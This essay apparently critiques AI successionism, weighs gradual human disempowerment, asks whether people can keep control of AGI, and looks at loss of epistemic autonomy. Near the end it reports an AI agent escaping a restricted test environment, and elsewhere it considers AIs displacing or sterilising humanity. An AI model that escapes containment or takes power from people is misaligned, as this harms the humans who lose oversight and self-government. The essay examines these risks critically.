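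*Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* says that intelligent machines are nearly inevitable and could displace people from existence rather quickly. This doesn't alarm Moravec much, because he sees the machines as humanity's children. He thinks people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expects people to have a comfortable retirement first, looked after for a while by "tame" superintelligences.

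The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017) argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity should arrange its own extinction and let artificial creatures take its place, once they could live much better lives than people while using fewer resources. He assumes that people will be able to build minds like their own in every way that matters morally, and that they can easily leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation would have fewer children, or have artificial ones. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do, but doesn't say that people who refuse would be doing wrong.

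Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from experience, is closer to Moravec. In *The future of AI*, he says that AI can be seen as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and that people should therefore embrace it with courage and pride. He is less clear than Shiller about the use of force. When an interviewer asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). That may be true, but murder is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victim.

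Calling succession inevitable doesn't justify it either. Death is inevitable, but that doesn't justify killing anyone. Sutton also argues against regulating AI out of fear, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. If regulation could stop succession, it isn't inevitable, and people have to decide whether they want it.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York meeting, argues for a "worthy successor". He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggests that if AI could carry the flame further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine, people should let it. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, understands him to mean that people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. But an AI that spread across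 the galaxy without feeling anything would not be a "worthy" successor, because it would not have kept consciousness alive.

### Would the successors be conscious?

Nobody knows whether AGI would be conscious, that is, whether it would have experiences such as pain or joy. If it weren't conscious, nothing could go well or badly for it, and if it replaced humanity, nobody would be left.

Shiller expects conscious machines mainly by analogy with animals, whose consciousness people infer from their behaviour. If an animal acts as people do because of similar processes in its brain, it probably has similar experiences, and he thinks the same would be true of a machine. This argument is strongest for a machine that copies the brain closely. A language model learns from text that people wrote, much of it about feelings, so it would probably write convincingly about feelings whether or not it had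 any.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) suggests that a robot has "a kind of consciousness" if it can simulate its next action and change its mind when the result looks bad. But a chess engine does something similar with every move, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything when it loses.

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* observes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that current AIs have nothing like them. It says that, besides being conscious, good successors should be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind and should care about art and philosophy. Almost any AI would study physics, because physics is useful for nearly every goal, but it might have no interest in music.

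One researcher told Vox that he didn't mind if people died out, because AIs trained on human writing would keep the human spirit alive. But libraries also preserve human writing, and if they survived after everyone died, no one would be left to read the books.

Shiller calls it a "very reasonable stance" to say that we may never know whether artificial minds exist. He replies that this leaves the moral question open, since a better theory of consciousness might settle the doubt. He is right, but until one does, his argument gives no reason to replace people.

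People who decide by expected value might be willing to replace humanity with AIs without being certain that the AIs are conscious. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Suppose such a cosmos would be ten times as good as a human future, and a cosmos of unconscious AIs would be worth nothing. Replacing humanity then has the higher expected value if the chance that the AIs are conscious is above 10%, even though there could be a nearly 90% chance that no conscious beings would be left.

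This calculation leaves out suffering. If there were a 20% chance of happy AIs, a 20% chance of equally miserable ones and a 60% chance of unconscious ones, the expected value of an AI future would be zero, and people should keep the human one. The calculation also assumes that humanity must choose now or lose the chance, when it could first take time to learn what consciousness is.

### Replacing or sharing

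Even if AIs would be conscious and happy, it doesn't follow that people should disappear. The third premise compares a world of AIs with a world of people, but there could also be a world with both.

Shiller argues for replacing people because they use a lot of resources, especially farmland, that could support many more artificial lives. This matters if AIs stay on Earth, but if they can spread through the Virgo Supercluster, leaving the sun to people would deprive AIs of only one of its ten trillion or so stars. In a 1993 essay, Moravec proposed a similar division. People would stay on Earth and live on taxes paid by robot industries, while superintelligences, which he thought too dangerous for Earth, grew in space. Shiller would allow small communities of people to remain for the sake of diversity.

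Torres doubts that sharing would last, because beings far superior to people would find them useless and in the way. That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't support the successionists' case, because an AI that killed everyone to gain one star in ten trillion would not be a very worthy successor.

People could also improve themselves. Shiller replies that human bodies are hard to fix and that starting again would probably be easier. Some critics argue that imperfection makes life worthwhile, since an achievement means more when failure is possible. Shiller thinks it very unlikely that people have exactly the right amount of misery, and points out that designers could give AIs whatever imperfections were good for them. This is a good reply to people who think human flaws are valuable in themselves. But parents who could have a child with better prospects by using a stranger's embryo don't usually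 think they ought to, even if they would like their own child to be healthier.

### Leaving and being pushed out

Suppose that in 2200 everyone agrees to have no more children. They have good evidence that their AIs are conscious and happy, nobody has pressured or deceived them, and AIs look after the last people until they die of old age. Suppose instead that people want humanity to continue, but the same AIs sterilise them and take their land. In both cases, by 2350 the AIs have the world to themselves and live equally good lives.

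If we consider only the final world, we can't distinguish these cases. In the second, the AIs take people's homes, prevent them from having the children they wanted, and overrule a decision that was theirs to make. This wrongs particular people, and the happiness of AIs elsewhere doesn't compensate them. Similarly, it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others.

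If we simply add up lives, what people lose in the second case hardly affects the total. Even if the AIs killed eight billion people who each had 40 years left, the loss would be 320 billion years of life. A supercluster with 10^23 inhabitants would produce that much life in about a ten-thousandth of a second. A defender of this approach could reply that AIs willing to kill would probably treat each other badly too. That may be true, but it makes the killing wrong only as a sign of how the AIs would treat each other.

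The peaceful case is much easier to defend. It wrongs nobody on the person-affecting view, because everyone alive agrees, and on the impersonal view it could be an improvement. But it would be extremely hard to carry out, because Shiller doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. If 1% of eight billion people went on having them, and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would number eight billion in about 460 years. Voluntary extinction therefore requires nearly everyone to agree, generation after generation. If the majority stopped the rest from having children, those people would be in the second case.

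It would also be slow. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or a thousand years. So Shiller's version gives no reason to hurry. A company that builds AGI this decade without knowing whether it will be conscious, or whether people will be able to say no to it, is not offering them the peaceful replacement Shiller describes.

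Shiller's argument also requires that people sacrifice little. He starts from the claim that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small gain, for instance by polluting, even if doing so changes who will exist. If so, he argues, it should also be right to do them great good at a small sacrifice. But for many people, having children is one of the most important things in life, and even those who don't want any may want humanity to continue. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly by providing human-like lives that continue after them. That is a reason to create them, but people could have them alongside human children.

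### May people prefer their own kind?

Successionists think that preferring humans is a prejudice. Shiller compares attachment to one's species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this attachment in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice". He argued that the universe has no point of view, so nothing can be important from its point of view. People can therefore care especially about people without claiming that humans are more important to the universe.

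Williams imagined powerful aliens coming to Earth, and thought that in the end only one question would remain, "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) applies the question to aliens who attack, which makes it easy to answer because people may defend themselves against an attacker of any species. The question is harder if the aliens are wiser and kinder than people and want to replace humanity to make a better world. Williams thought that a human who sided with such aliens would be making a strange mistake about where values come from.

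Williams's argument has a gap. University notes entitled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that critics of human privilege don't need a cosmic point of view either. A person can judge from a human point of view that animals or AIs matter just as much. The notes also raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable. Most people admire loyalty to a family and condemn loyalty to a race, so calling something loyalty doesn't settle whether it is right. According to *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, the philosopher Julian Savulescu similarly objects that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism, and that species membership is morally arbitrary.

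But the charge of prejudice is a weak objection to not creating conscious AIs, though a serious one to mistreating them. A racist harms people who exist, while someone who declines to build a conscious AI harms nobody, because the AI never exists to lose anything. Parents may spend their money on their own child rather than a stranger's, but they may not steal the stranger's food. Similarly, people may decide to keep having children instead of building successors, but if conscious AIs existed, being human wouldn't entitle anyone to torture them or delete them for fun.

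Successionists could reply with Savulescu's argument that parents choosing between embryos should select the child who can expect the best life, which Shiller extends to artificial children. If that principle is right, people can choose wrongly without harming anyone. But Savulescu was writing about parents who want a child and must choose which one. It is a large step from there to saying that all parents should give up having human children.

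*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism appeals to people who feel uneasy about building dangerous AI, because it lets them see the danger as progress. That may explain why some of them believe it, and attachment to humanity may explain why most people don't, but neither explanation shows who is right.

### Are AIs humanity's children?

Moravec and Sutton both compare AIs to children. Good parents don't want to control their children forever, and they hope their children will surpass them. Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. They wouldn't, and if AIs were conscious, a button that killed them would need a very good justification.

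But parents already know a lot about what a child will be like. Thousands of generations have shown that children are conscious, usually come to love other people, and can't overpower everyone else. Nobody has that experience with AGI. Parents also give children more freedom as their judgement improves, and police can still stop adults who turn violent. A superintelligence might get all its freedom at once, with nobody able to take it back.

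Children don't normally replace their parents by force. They take over as their parents grow old, and have human children in turn. If a grown son threw his parents out of their house because he could make better use of it, we wouldn't say he had simply outgrown them.

The comparison is most useful as a warning about how people should treat AIs. Sutton argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. But in 1993, Moravec saw little wrong with keeping even very superior machines in bondage, because designers could build them to enjoy it. If Sutton is right, people who build conscious AGI might have to either wrong it by controlling it or endanger themselves by freeing it. They can avoid both by not building it, just as a couple who could only raise a child in a cage would do better not to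 have one.

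## What would people lose if machines made the important decisions?

AI could leave people alive and comfortable but take over everything important that they do. To see whether that would be bad, suppose AGI never lies or harms anyone and acts to make people's lives go well. Over a few decades it comes to run hospitals, courts, companies and ministries better than people did. Anyone who still objects to this world must think that human agency matters for reasons other than keeping people safe.

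Agency takes several forms. Personal autonomy means running one's own life, for instance by choosing a job or a partner. Collective self-government means deciding together how to run a society. A third form is the exercise of skill, such as setting a broken bone or designing a bridge. A person can have one form without the others. For example, a retired surgeon in a dictatorship may spend her days as she likes, but she has no say in the government and no longer performs surgery.

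In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss. People are dominated if AI has illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they lose the ability to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and meaning, and disenfranchised if humanity no longer influences where civilisation goes. A benevolent AGI would try to avoid incapacitating people, but it could still disenfranchise them, and perhaps dominate them. Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad, but he notes that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it, so the answer may depend on who held power before.

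### A guardian who always chooses well

Suppose a guardian chooses a young woman's degree, husband and city. The guardian knows her better than she knows herself, and her life goes better than if she had chosen for herself. She has lost nothing if choice matters only for its results.

Most people would say that she has lost something, but they may not fully believe the story, because real guardians make mistakes. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. That argument wouldn't apply to an AGI that did know better.

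If the guardian always picked what she would have picked, one day before she made up her mind, she would have the same husband either way. But he would probably be hurt to learn that she never chose him, because part of what people want from a marriage is to be chosen. Promises and apologies are similar, since a guardian's apology on someone's behalf doesn't mean the same thing as their own. But hardly anyone wants to choose their own dose of antibiotics, so choosing seems to have a lot of value in itself for some decisions and almost none for others. A kind AGI could understand this and leave decisions about marriage to people while it handled the antibiotics.

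Self-government would be harder to preserve under AGI. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a slave whose kind master never interferes. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. He concludes that freedom requires more than a lack of interference. It requires non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power over you. Bales cites Robert Sparrow, who argues that people should want to avoid being dominated by AI even if it never uses its power. If AGI ran the army and the economy, people could live as they pleased only as long as it allowed them to.

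But a kindly master is frightening largely because he might change his mind, or die and leave the slave to a cruel son. An AGI that was certain to stay kind wouldn't pose that danger. Pettit could reply that the slave still lives by someone else's permission, which is degrading in itself. This seems right about a human master, who claims to rank above a fellow human, but it is less clear that a machine that claimed no such rank would degrade people.

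Power over others isn't always domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. People might consent to AGI in the same way. But the players can leave the team or get the coach dismissed, so the comparison works only if people could dismiss the AGI.

Self-government also has good results. The economist Amartya Sen observed that famines don't happen in functioning democracies, because governments that face elections have to prevent them. A kind AGI would prevent famines too, so this can't be a reason to keep voting. Most voters wouldn't lose much influence either, since one vote almost never decides an election with 100 million voters. They would, however, lose their standing as people who answer only to each other. People in many colonies wanted independence even when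 they expected their own officials to be less experienced than the colonial ones. That is some evidence that people value this standing, though colonial rule also treated one people as inferior to another, and AGI would rule everyone alike.

Even if self-government is valuable in itself, other things can be worth more. Suppose a kind AGI had been in charge in 1800 and had abolished slavery everywhere that year. People would have lost the chance to abolish it themselves after decades of argument and several wars, but it would have been monstrous to keep anyone enslaved to preserve that chance.

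### How power could pass to AI without a takeover

Nobody would need to decide to put AGI in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to seize power and every system did what its operators asked. Their argument goes like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them, for example by voting, but largely because they can't work without people.
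2. AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Competition will push companies and states to use it, and those that refuse will lose out.
4. Economies, cultures and states will then have less need to serve people, and people will have fewer ways to make them do so.
5. Each loss of influence will make the others harder to prevent.
6. So people could permanently lose their influence over civilisation.

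In the American economy, about 60% of output pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending. So companies mostly pay people to make things that people want. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have more reason to serve whoever still had money, including other companies and their AI systems. People would also stop learning skills that AI was about to make worthless. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies that replace junior staff with AI cut off their supply of future experts.

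The change could begin long before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will probably first face competition from teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could start to drift away from those values while people still seem to be doing the work.

One objection is that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite tractors and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do more complicated ones. That is a good reply if AGI arrives, because AGI by definition does nearly all intellectual work. Plumbers and nurses might keep their jobs longer, until someone built good enough robots.

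People could also live on investments or government payments. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* thinks it would be fine if less than 1% of the world's income went to people, as long as they lived well and AI treated them well. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times the size of today's whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They accept that it needn't make anyone poorer, but still think it would be an enormous loss, because people could no longer decide how most of the world's resources were used.

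Kulveit and colleagues also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. A kind AGI would try to avoid this, but an AGI loyal to one company might bid for land on that company's behalf without considering the total effect. Owning capital might not protect people. They cite English aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to industrialists, although the aristocrats didn't starve.

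The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote, spread and read most text, harmful ideas could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now produce the same character with a little prompting.

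Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress that persona, so the example also shows people noticing a problem and dealing with it. Ideas also have to appeal to people as long as people are the audience, but things that appeal to people can still harm them, as gambling does. Kulveit and colleagues add that human culture could thrive and still stop mattering. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while other people run the states they live in.

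States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why governments educate their citizens and give them rights. Their main evidence is rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Human soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the parliament.

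Norway is a counterexample, since it has enormous oil revenues and a healthy democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so good institutions can apparently survive when the government comes to depend less on taxpayers. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and don't fight in wars, but politicians court them because they vote. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work, staff its ministries and defend the country, and no democracy has yet had a government that could do without its citizens.

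A kind AGI might refuse to fire on protesters more reliably than soldiers do, but it would then be deciding which government orders were carried out. If it obeyed every order, that power would go to whoever gave the orders. In both cases, ordinary people would lose a check on their rulers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution might not make up for another's failure. For example, if governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Because parliament could cancel that income, it would give people less bargaining power than wages for work that somebody needed.

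Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out resistance. Every feedback loop in it makes things worse, and nobody strikes, protests or elects a government that bans anything. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He is surely right that people wouldn't give up this much without resisting, and a kind AGI would presumably warn them.

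Warnings don't always help, though. Fishermen often know they are destroying a fishery, but a boat that stays in port just leaves the fish to the others. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that limited AI to protect their citizens would fall behind those that didn't. Resistance may also get harder with time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that officials who keep letting an AGI decide get less practice at judging for themselves and eventually lose the expertise to challenge it. Jedlička doesn't think resistance would make the transition safe. He suggests the worst disruption could come from conflict among people who expect AGI, perhaps before anyone has built it.

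Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI, and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more the limits cost companies, the harder companies will try to get around them. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop people from losing influence. Their argument gives good reasons to expect pressure towards disempowerment, but we can't infer from it how likely people are to give in.

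### What would be left to do?

Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank could feel as though they were writing a great novel. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

Some people may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine mainly because they are used to the lives they have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine, about half wanted to stay, at least when he said nothing bad about their life outside. The machine is also a poor model of a world with AGI, where the cures would be real. Nozick's less famous "result machine" is a much closer model, because it produces in the real world whatever result its user would have produced. For example, it would cure all the patients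 a doctor would have cured, without the doctor treating any of them.

Many doctors would feel they had lost something if machines took over their work, even if every patient got well. But a doctor who refused to use a better machine and let patients die so that she could keep practising would be a terrible doctor. Exercising skill may be valuable in itself, but not enough to justify delaying sick people's treatment.

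People could lose opportunities for achievement. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process by which someone competently brings something about, and argues that it is valuable largely because it exercises the will and reason. A mathematician who asks AGI for a proof and gets it in a minute has not achieved much. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this an "achievement gap" and argue that automation could leave people with less and less to take credit for.

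Bradford argues, though, that an achievement can be valuable even if its product is worth nothing. People admire those who climb Everest, although a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet chess is more popular than ever. So AGI would not end achievement. But most people think curing a disease is a greater achievement than solving an equally difficult puzzle, because the cure matters to someone. With AGI, people could still achieve what athletes do but probably not what medical researchers do.

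Bernard Suits considered such a world in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use clubs. In his utopia, machines do everything necessary, so only games are left. The Grasshopper, the book's hero, thinks this is the ideal life. But he also has a vision of people who build houses nobody needs, or investigate questions that computers have already answered. When they find out they have only been playing games, they decide that their lives aren't worth living.

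In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom suggests the problem could go further than Suits imagined. AGI might make hobbies and family duties pointless as well as jobs. People would have little reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and a robot might raise children better than their parents could. He calls this deep redundancy, as opposed to the shallow redundancy of losing a job.

Bostrom still thinks people could have purposes. Some things require a particular person. If a woman wants her brother at her wedding, even a more charming robot can't take his place, and no machine can honour someone's dead parents for them. People can also adopt goals that they must reach by their own efforts, such as running a marathon. And he argues that pleasure, rich experiences and activities done for their own sake can make a life good even without much purpose.

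This is a strong reply to the claim that life without necessary work would be meaningless. Many retired people already live well in much the way Bostrom describes. However, it doesn't address the loss of self-government. The brother at the wedding has a purpose that no machine can take over, but he still has no say in how AGI runs the world.

### Would AGI give people more control over their lives?

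Supporters of AGI can argue that it would increase agency overall:

1. Illness, poverty and toil are among the main things that stop people living as they choose.
2. AGI would greatly reduce all of them.
3. Most people have little influence over the important decisions anyway.
4. So most people would gain much more control over their lives than they would lose.

Altman and Pachocki make a similar case when they promise AI that helps people pursue their own goals and increases their capabilities. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night and spends 50 hours a week working and commuting has 62 waking hours left. If they no longer had to work and had the same income, they would have 112 hours to use as they liked, about 80% more. A person with tuberculosis or severe depression could gain even more.

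The argument is strongest for people who have very little agency now. A garment worker in a dictatorship doesn't choose her government, and she may not be able to choose her job either. If a kind AGI replaced the dictator and gave her an income, she would gain a great deal of personal autonomy without losing any self-government. She would lose the chance of her country one day becoming a democracy, but she might reasonably think the gain was worth it.

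Free time alone doesn't make people freer. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The unemployed villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before. Because they were also poor and humiliated, we can't infer from the study how people made rich by AGI would live, though it does suggest that they would need more than leisure.

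The argument also adds together two kinds of agency that may not belong in one total. Suppose everyone gains 50 hours a week to garden, travel and see friends, but humanity loses its say over war, law and the settlement of space. People would have more personal autonomy but no collective self-government. Whether they would have more agency overall depends on how much each kind matters, and supporters can't settle that by counting hours. As with AGI's other benefits, limited AI might provide much of the freedom from illness and toil while leaving people in charge.

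### Control as a reason to build and a reason to stop

OpenAI's leaders say that they want people to keep both forms of agency. In a November 2026 interview, Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that he and Brockman agree that handing it over would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Later that month, they published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which says that AI should maximise human empowerment and that people should stay in control. They give this aim as their reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting how far superintelligence exceeds people.

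Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

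One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to compute, but a company could make a model much more powerful without changing the score, for instance by giving it better tools or letting it act on its own.

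In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the statement, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little unfair, because a speed limit that rises when engineers improve the road is still a limit. But Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. Without those details, a limit would not slow companies down. OpenAI has stopped at least once, though only for a while. It says that it paused work on its most powerful models in September after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

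Keeping people in control can be a reason both to build AI and to limit it. A strong horse gives its rider more control over a journey than a weak one does, but a horse too strong to hold gives the rider very little. If AI is like this, people should make it more capable up to some point and then stop. It would be hard to recognise that point before passing it, and to persuade every company to stop there.

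OpenAI's statement also uses "control" to mean two things. AI gives individuals more control when it helps them get what they want, and humanity has control when people together can steer the future. These can conflict. Suppose everyone had a personal AGI that negotiated on their behalf with everyone else's. Each person might get more of what they wanted, while the AGIs worked out laws and treaties that nobody could understand. OpenAI seems aware that it may sometimes have to compromise, since its *Our principles* mentions possible future periods when it would have to trade off some empowerment.

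Controlling systems that people can't understand is much harder but perhaps not impossible. A passenger can control where a taxi goes without knowing how the engine works, as long as she can name a destination, tell whether she has arrived, and stop the taxi if it goes the wrong way. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that AI's creators admit they can't fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them. That lack of understanding matters less if people can judge the results.

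People can sometimes catch an AGI's bad decisions without reviewing all of them. Suppose an AGI that runs a health service makes a million decisions a day, and 100 inspectors can each review 20 of them. They would see only 0.2% of the decisions, but if 1% of all decisions were bad, a random sample of 2,000 would include about 20 bad ones. The inspectors would soon discover the problem, provided they could recognise a bad decision. They could probably do so if patients died, but not if the AGI had designed an economic policy whose effects would take 50 years to appear. They could ask another AGI to check the policy, but then they would have to trust that AGI.

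The same problem arises in building the systems. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) says that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". If people no longer understood the research, they could probably do little more than approve each step. In *AI #197* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing the future over to AI, but he thinks that once superintelligence exists there will be very strong pressure to do it, even if the superintelligence is aligned. He says that all the known alternatives look worse in one way or another, and that ruling out a handover is not itself a plan.

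A kind AGI might let people overrule it whenever they wanted. If it was nearly always right, they would hardly ever do so, and after a generation or two they might no longer be able to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that what matters is whether people can take back a task in practice, not whether they have the right to. It recommends keeping human expertise and independent backup systems, and rehearsing the switch to them. A health service that did this would have to let some human doctors treat patients, because doctors who never practise lose their skills. If the AGI was much better than those doctors, some of their patients would die each year who could have lived. A government might find it hard to convince the families that keeping the power to dismiss even a perfectly kind AGI was worth those deaths.

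## Would people still think for themselves?

Besides taking over decisions, AGI could weaken people's epistemic autonomy by doing their thinking for them. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant how to vote in a referendum on nuclear power and follows its advice. Her vote counts as much as anyone's, but she can't explain her choice, and she would have voted the other way if the assistant had told her to.

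Epistemic autonomy differs from being right, being informed or being free to speak. A pupil who copies the correct answer is right but hasn't worked it out. A man who can recite the day's headlines is informed but may never have wondered whether they are true. The woman in the referendum is free to say what she likes, but on nuclear power she can only repeat what she has heard. A political prisoner with no newspapers may be wrong about many things and still think for himself.

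Someone who opposes AGI on these grounds could reason as follows:

1. It is valuable for people to reach their beliefs by their own reasoning.
2. AGI would make this rarer. People would get out of practice, whoever controlled the AGI could steer what they believed, and AGI would discover things that nobody understood.
3. People could not easily recover what they had lost.
4. So the loss of epistemic autonomy is a reason not to build AGI.

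### Kant and Mill

In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant described immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He thought people were to blame for it when they lacked courage rather than intelligence. He wrote that it is comfortable to have a book that understands for us, a pastor who acts as our conscience and a doctor who chooses our diet, and that we don't need to think as long as we can pay. An AI assistant could fill all three roles for a small monthly fee.

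Kant thought that adults who let a pastor or doctor think for them were living like children, even if the advice was right. But a child follows guidance because she can't yet judge who deserves her trust. An adult who has good reasons to trust her doctor, and would change doctors if those reasons no longer held, is using her own understanding to decide when to rely on someone else's.

John Stuart Mill cared more about results. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that even a true opinion becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it. People forget the reasons for it, then forget what it means, and can't defend it against a clever opponent. He also thought that mental powers, like muscles, grow stronger only with use. He imagined machines in human form that built houses, tried legal cases and said prayers, and thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

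AGI could help with the first of Mill's problems, because it could argue against any opinion better than most human opponents. It wouldn't help with the second if people only listened, because watching a debate exercises the mind very little.

If everyone trusts the same AGI, everyone makes the same mistakes, and nobody is in a position to notice them. Someone who cares only about truth might still think all this effort is a mistake, because a person can be right more often by trusting AGI. Suppose a man would be right about 70 out of 100 difficult questions and AGI about 95. He gets 95 right if he always trusts AGI, but only 70 if he trusts himself whenever they disagree. This is a good argument for one man on one day, but it doesn't account for everyone getting the same five questions wrong.

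### Getting out of practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, but the students who used it then scored 17% lower than those without AI on an exam that everyone took unaided. The version with hints raised practice grades by 127%. On the exam, though, those students did about as well as the ones who had practised without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

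Adults can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with programming tools that were new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. They weren't significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

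Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how the programmers used the assistant. The four who let it write all their code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two others, who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own methods, the most curious ones might have learned more anyway.

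Both experiments tested whether people acquire a new skill. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suggests that experts may also lose skills they already have. It followed 19 experienced doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI.

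Zhou warns that the patients in the two periods differed and that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. The second group included more men, but that can't explain the fall, because men are more likely to have adenomas.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after stopping, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had given it up. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover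 when the help is gone. That counts against the third premise, but it is less reassuring about AGI, because people would probably keep using it.

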